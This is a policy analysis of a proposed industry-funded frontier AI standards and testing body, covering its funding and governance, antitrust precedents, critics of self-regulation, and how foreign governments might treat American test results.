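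The biggest change is the loss of federal oversight, which removes outside approval of rules, the right of appeal to a public body and any prospect of a compulsory levy. If the three labs fund the Authority equally, one lab's departure would cut its income by a third.

Certifying auditors would improve on the essay, in which Hassabis only wanted to encourage them. It would also give the Authority power over people who might criticise its funders. An auditor who had published a harsh report might worry about getting their certificate renewed, so the Authority would need to publish its criteria and let auditors appeal to someone outside it.

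The Authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models to assess. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay out of the first round, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. Staying out would spare them the early costs, but the three founders could then settle the tests before other companies join. Some people in the industry already worried that open-source developers would have little part in writing the standards.

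### When rivals agree on standards or a slowdown

Gomez's word "cartel" raises a legal question as well as a political one, because antitrust law applies to both joint standards and a joint slowdown. Joint standards are often lawful because they can make products safer or easier to compare, but companies can break the law by using a standard to keep a rival out.

The 1988 Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* shows how companies can sway a private standards body. Makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. Approval failed by four votes. The Court held that the steel company being sued couldn't claim the legal protection companies have when they lobby a government, even though many governments adopted the association's code.

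The Authority could face a similar claim if closed labs voted, without a good safety reason, for a requirement that open models couldn't meet. Balanced voting and published evidence would help its defence. A 2004 federal law limits the antitrust exposure of standards organisations that use open and balanced procedures, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part.

An agreement to slow down would be harder to defend. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Labs that jointly delayed their models because they considered racing unsafe would be making a similar argument. A court might treat AI differently, but labs could not rely on that.

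Each lab can slow down without an agreement. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would do so. The legal risk grows if labs privately promise to wait for one another. An antitrust exemption for slowdowns approved by a federal supervisor wouldn't help the Authority, which would have no such supervisor. Dropping federal oversight also makes the July plan's most far-reaching power the hardest to use.

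The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would reduce the uncertainty, but rivals and state governments could still sue.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Such information reveals fairly little about a company's commercial plans. But a testing body that received every model before release would learn each lab's launch dates and its models' strengths, so it should keep those details from any board member who works for a competitor.

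### Two explanations for the labs' support

One explanation for the labs' support is that each needs rules that bind its rivals. A lab that delays a model to fix a fault loses customers to labs that don't, unless the same rule binds them all. Hassabis describes the labs as "locked in" a commercial and geopolitical race, and Altman wanted his forum to guard against pressures that lead to unsafe racing. Another explanation is that the labs expect regulation anyway and prefer a regulator they can shape.

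Either explanation would lead other labs to praise Hassabis's essay, so their endorsements don't show which is right. A better test is how a lab reacts to a rule that would bind its competitors but that it doesn't control.

A Massachusetts bill would require large AI developers to hire outside evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic had split from other technology companies over the bill. Anthropic backed it, while Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations every four* (2026). OpenAI wanted the state to copy Illinois, which requires third-party audits once a year.

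Anthropic's position fits the first explanation. OpenAI's is harder to interpret because the Illinois law would also bind its rivals. It may have objected to the frequency of the reviews or to having different rules in each state. But the Massachusetts evaluators would also review the models themselves, the part of Hassabis's plan that the labs had praised.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add requirements to its AI safety law. Such requests can still be self-interested, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes the criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. Anthropic would also gain from a law requiring what it already does. It has prepared a risk report and let METR review it, so mandatory risk reports would probably be less of a burden for it than for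 a company starting from nothing.

The labs' approach to the G7 fits the second explanation better. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the companies as asking governments to share some oversight responsibilities with them, which would give the companies a permanent role in supervising themselves.

The Standards Authority's lack of government oversight is weaker evidence than it seems that the three companies want to control their regulator, because they first sought federal involvement and the White House told them to start alone. Their choices about the charter will be more revealing. They don't need Congress to give independent members a majority, pay several years' funding in advance or let outsiders choose the auditors for each model. Labs that mainly want a rule to bind their rivals would lose little by accepting all three terms.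 If the companies refuse, it becomes much more likely that they want to control their regulator.

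## How critics and governments outside the United States responded

Some critics of Hassabis's plan would reject it even with a much better charter, because they don't believe an industry can regulate itself. Governments abroad may have little say in the charter, but they would have to decide whether to trust safety tests run by an American body funded by American companies.

### Critics who reject self-regulation

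Kahn reports that two technology analysts criticized the plan within a week of the essay's publication. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that "self-regulation is not viable" because it would necessarily create conflicts of interest and most tech vendors lack the capacity for it. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would keep racing regardless of the harm it caused.

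Henein's point about capacity is weak here because, although most software companies couldn't test a model for biological risks, the Standards Body would cover only a few very rich labs and would hire its own testers. His point about conflicts of interest is much stronger, and the pollution audits in Gujarat support it. Levy's complaint is mainly about motives. Google would probably gain from a predictable regulator, but the proposal could still be a good one. The plan also allows, in vague terms, for a coordinated slowdown, which would be an odd request from an industry intent on racing.

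The criticism grew in September, when the labs were planning a body without government oversight. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan, who also lists the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the critics. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) objects that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more freedom to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

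Supporters reasonably reply that "self-regulation" can mean either a voluntary club or a supervised organisation like FINRA, and that the two are very different. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier lab except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is a voluntary club because it lacks the statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that FINRA has.

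That reply would work for the last phase of Hassabis's plan, if Congress passed the necessary law. It is less convincing for the voluntary phase, when the Standards Body would have government oversight at most. It fails for the labs' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have none of the three features. So by Lawfare's own test, Gates and Clegg were right to worry about the body the labs were building.

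The reply also doesn't address Wilkins's concern about who takes part. A private regulator could give workers and civil-society groups seats on its board, but Hassabis doesn't mention them. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public wouldn't trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examined the effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. A tester could examine a model's effects on privacy before release, but could learn much less about its effects on jobs, which depend on what employers do with it afterwards. Labour and competition agencies are better placed to deal with those effects, and the Standards Body could reasonably leave that work to them, as long as they didn't use its existence as an excuse to do nothing.

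### Critics who would give it a smaller role

The Roosevelt Institute's other September article describes a similar risk. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, argues that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele's main worry is that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly stresses that the labs' decisions need to serve the public interest.

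Hassabis could accept nearly all of this. His essay doesn't ask Congress to repeal other laws or stop passing new ones, and it gives federal agencies a part in the tests that involve national security. But some people support the plan because they see it as a substitute for regulation. David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation, and politicians who agree could cite the Standards Body as a reason to reject stricter laws.

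A charter can't prevent that argument, but the law that made testing compulsory could limit the damage by stating that a pass doesn't protect a lab from lawsuits and that states and other federal agencies keep their powers. The labs would probably resist, because a single set of rules is part of the appeal of a national tester. Their reaction would help show whether they wanted the Standards Body in addition to other regulation or instead of it.

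Kahn reluctantly defends the plan. He doubts that FINRA is the best model, but thinks it may be the closest thing to AI regulation that the United States will get under the current administration. This is probably the best argument for the plan, but it assumes that the alternative is no regulation, and it would be much weaker if Congress became willing to create a stronger regulator.

### Bengio's demand for a timetable

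Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests. But he said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, Kahn reports. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis would encourage outside auditors, but his only condition for making the tests mandatory is that they first prove effective.

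The best reply to Bengio is that a fixed date could force companies to pass tests that don't work. A bad mandatory test would keep safe models off the market and officially approve dangerous ones. This objection is serious because testing methods are still unsettled.

But Hassabis's condition also has problems. Suppose five of the models tested in a year have a dangerous fault, and the tests miss one such fault in ten. The chance that they catch all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so even tests this flawed would probably go a year without a known miss. Supporters of mandatory testing could declare the tests effective too early, and opponents could demand more evidence for years. A lab that preferred to stay in a voluntary system would also have a reason not to help improve the tests.

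Congress could combine the two positions by making testing compulsory on a set date, perhaps two years after the Standards Body opened, unless the federal supervisor published specific reasons for a delay. Each delay would last no more than six months. Labs would have a reason to help fix weak tests before the deadline, since they would then have to pass them.

### What public money would fix

If taxpayers paid for the Standards Body, the conflict of interest Henein raised would be much smaller, and Levy would have less reason to call the plan self-serving. Most of the other objections would remain. Large labs could still lobby a public agency for standards that smaller rivals couldn't afford, and the agency could still ignore workers. Bengio's objection wouldn't change, because it concerns compulsion rather than money.

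Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and has brought top technical staff into government despite paying less than private companies. This counts against Hassabis's argument that a government department would be too slow and short of resources, since a well-run public institute can apparently recruit good testers without the labs' money.

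The British institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on the labs' goodwill, which came under strain in September. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the 22nd. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

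*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says British regulation lacks independent verification of safety claims, statutory powers for model access and a power to stop dangerous systems. All three would be just as useful to a body funded by the labs.

Public funding would also expose a tester to the politics that worry Gadinis. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had three leaders, or intended leaders, within a few months. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of the agency that houses the centre took over temporarily. Nobody gave a reason for Fall's departure, though Kahn says the centre is thought to have lost influence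 in power struggles inside the administration. Such turnover would make it hard for any tester to keep its standards consistent, although excluding a former Anthropic employee may have been a sensible precaution against bias.

### What governments said about frontier AI

Foreign governments have mostly addressed the wider question of who should oversee frontier AI. Their two joint statements from the autumn don't mention Hassabis or the Standards Body, so they are evidence only of what governments want from any tester.

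The first was a call for control of frontier models. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is dated 21 September and lists as signatories leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among them. The United States and China, which have the leading AI industries, had not signed by then, and neither had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

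The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, and UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hassabis wants similar work done, but his proposed body would convene labs rather than states when those thresholds are crossed. The call doesn't define an independent evaluator or say who should pay one, so a strict industry-funded scheme could meet its request to companies, but not its request to UN members.

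The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a separate approach. In a speech at the UN on 22 September, he committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Burnham also wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

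The institute said on 12 October that it wants to help developers agree on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it does not seek to mandate requirements. This role would fit quite easily with a voluntary Standards Body, and would also overlap with the work of the labs' planned Authority. However, the institute already works with the US government's testing centre, so it has little need of an industry body to reach American testers.

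Britain, France and Japan did sign the second joint statement, on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither Google nor the US government is on the list. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation.

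The words "or recognized" matter most for an industry-funded body because they would let a government adopt a standard written by a private organisation, perhaps in another country. But a public body would have to recognise the standard and supervise compliance. The Standards Authority, as reported in September, has no such body behind it, although two of its three founders signed the declaration. The declaration is weaker on testing. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which would let a lab keep choosing its own evaluator.

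The European Union has the least need to wait for an American tester. Its AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models, and those powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, but the Act requires them to be independent of any provider of AI models, so testers whose salaries came mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might not qualify.

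Before Hassabis published his essay, the EU had set out its general position at a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the meeting as the first UN gathering of all members devoted to AI governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, the EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The US speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

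Kahn reports that in a July speech in Shanghai, Chinese President Xi Jinping argued that countries should develop AI together and that no single country should dominate it. Xi also offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations, and the speech supported China's push to shape global rules through its World AI Cooperation Organization. Kahn doesn't present the speech as an answer to Hassabis, but a US-led body would be hard to reconcile with Xi's position.

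China's offer of training may appeal to many governments. The Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Brookings notes that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with few AI experts may care more about whether an American tester will train its officials than about who pays the tester.

### Why American test results might not travel

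The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry arbitrate international standards. It quotes no officials from any of the four, but the prediction is plausible.

One concern is competition. Hassabis's Standards Body would test models from any country, so it could fail a French or Korean model while getting most of its money from the developer's American competitors. Even if the body was right to fail a French model, a French minister would have trouble defending the decision at home.

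American policy is another concern. If the White House could ask labs to keep models from British testers, it could also ask the Standards Body to withhold results. Some findings about cyber and biological capabilities would be classified anyway. A foreign regulator might then learn that a model had passed but not what the testers had found.

The tests might also suit American conditions better than foreign ones. Safeguards that block a dangerous request in English may not block it in Korean or Swahili, and a tester with a US mandate has less reason to check other languages.

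Kahn counters with the example of medicines. Many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the FDA's decisions, although nothing obliges them to. He suggests that a sufficiently strict AI body could become the global standard-setter in the same way. The comparison also helps Hassabis's case for industry funding, because the FDA depends heavily on industry fees and foreign regulators still trust its decisions.

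The FDA has advantages that the Standards Body would lack at first. It is a public agency whose reviews and fees are compulsory, and foreign regulators have had decades to see how its decisions turn out. They can also demand a drug company's trial data and reach their own decisions. The Standards Body would start as a voluntary tester with five funders and no track record, so it would be asking foreign regulators for much more trust.

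Reliance on the FDA is also most useful to regulators that lack the resources to repeat its work, and the same would probably be true for AI. The EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan, however, all belong to a network of public testing institutes with the United States and five other countries. In July the network completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its better-equipped members could treat an American result as a second opinion alongside their own tests.

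Companies abroad would probably adapt to American rules, as Hassabis expects. A French lab that wanted American customers would try to pass the American test, but the French government could still run its own test. Kahn also notes that market rules would not cover a model a government built for its own military, because nobody would need to sell it in the United States.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic AI risks despite their rivalry. If so, a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons would be a better first candidate for international acceptance than a test for bias or privacy, on which countries' laws differ.

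### What a foreign regulator would need to see

A regulator in Seoul or Brussels doesn't have to settle whether industry funding is wrong in principle. It needs enough information to judge a particular result, and some protection if the result turns out to be mistaken. At a minimum, it should ask for:

- The funding terms, including each company's share, when it can stop paying, and whether foreign developers pay on the same basis as American ones.
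- A US public authority that supervises the tester and can correct it. Without one, a foreign government that recognised the results would have to do all the supervising itself.
- The written standard and a report in a common format, giving the number of attempts, the uncertainty and any gaps in access. The Paris signatories have already agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardised format.
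- Results for the version on sale in its own country, in the languages people use there.
- A statement of whether anyone, including the US government, removed findings from the report. The reasons could stay secret.
- Prompt warning of a dangerous fault, through a secure channel if necessary.
- The right to retest a model without asking the lab or Washington for permission each time.

The last item would be the hardest to get and the most valuable. Suppose the Standards Body passes 20 models in a year and two of the passes are wrong. A foreign institute that retests five models at random has only about a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two, and even then it might miss the fault. Four institutes that each tested a different five could cover all 20. The labs would have to agree in advance to give them access, and the US government would have to agree not to block it.
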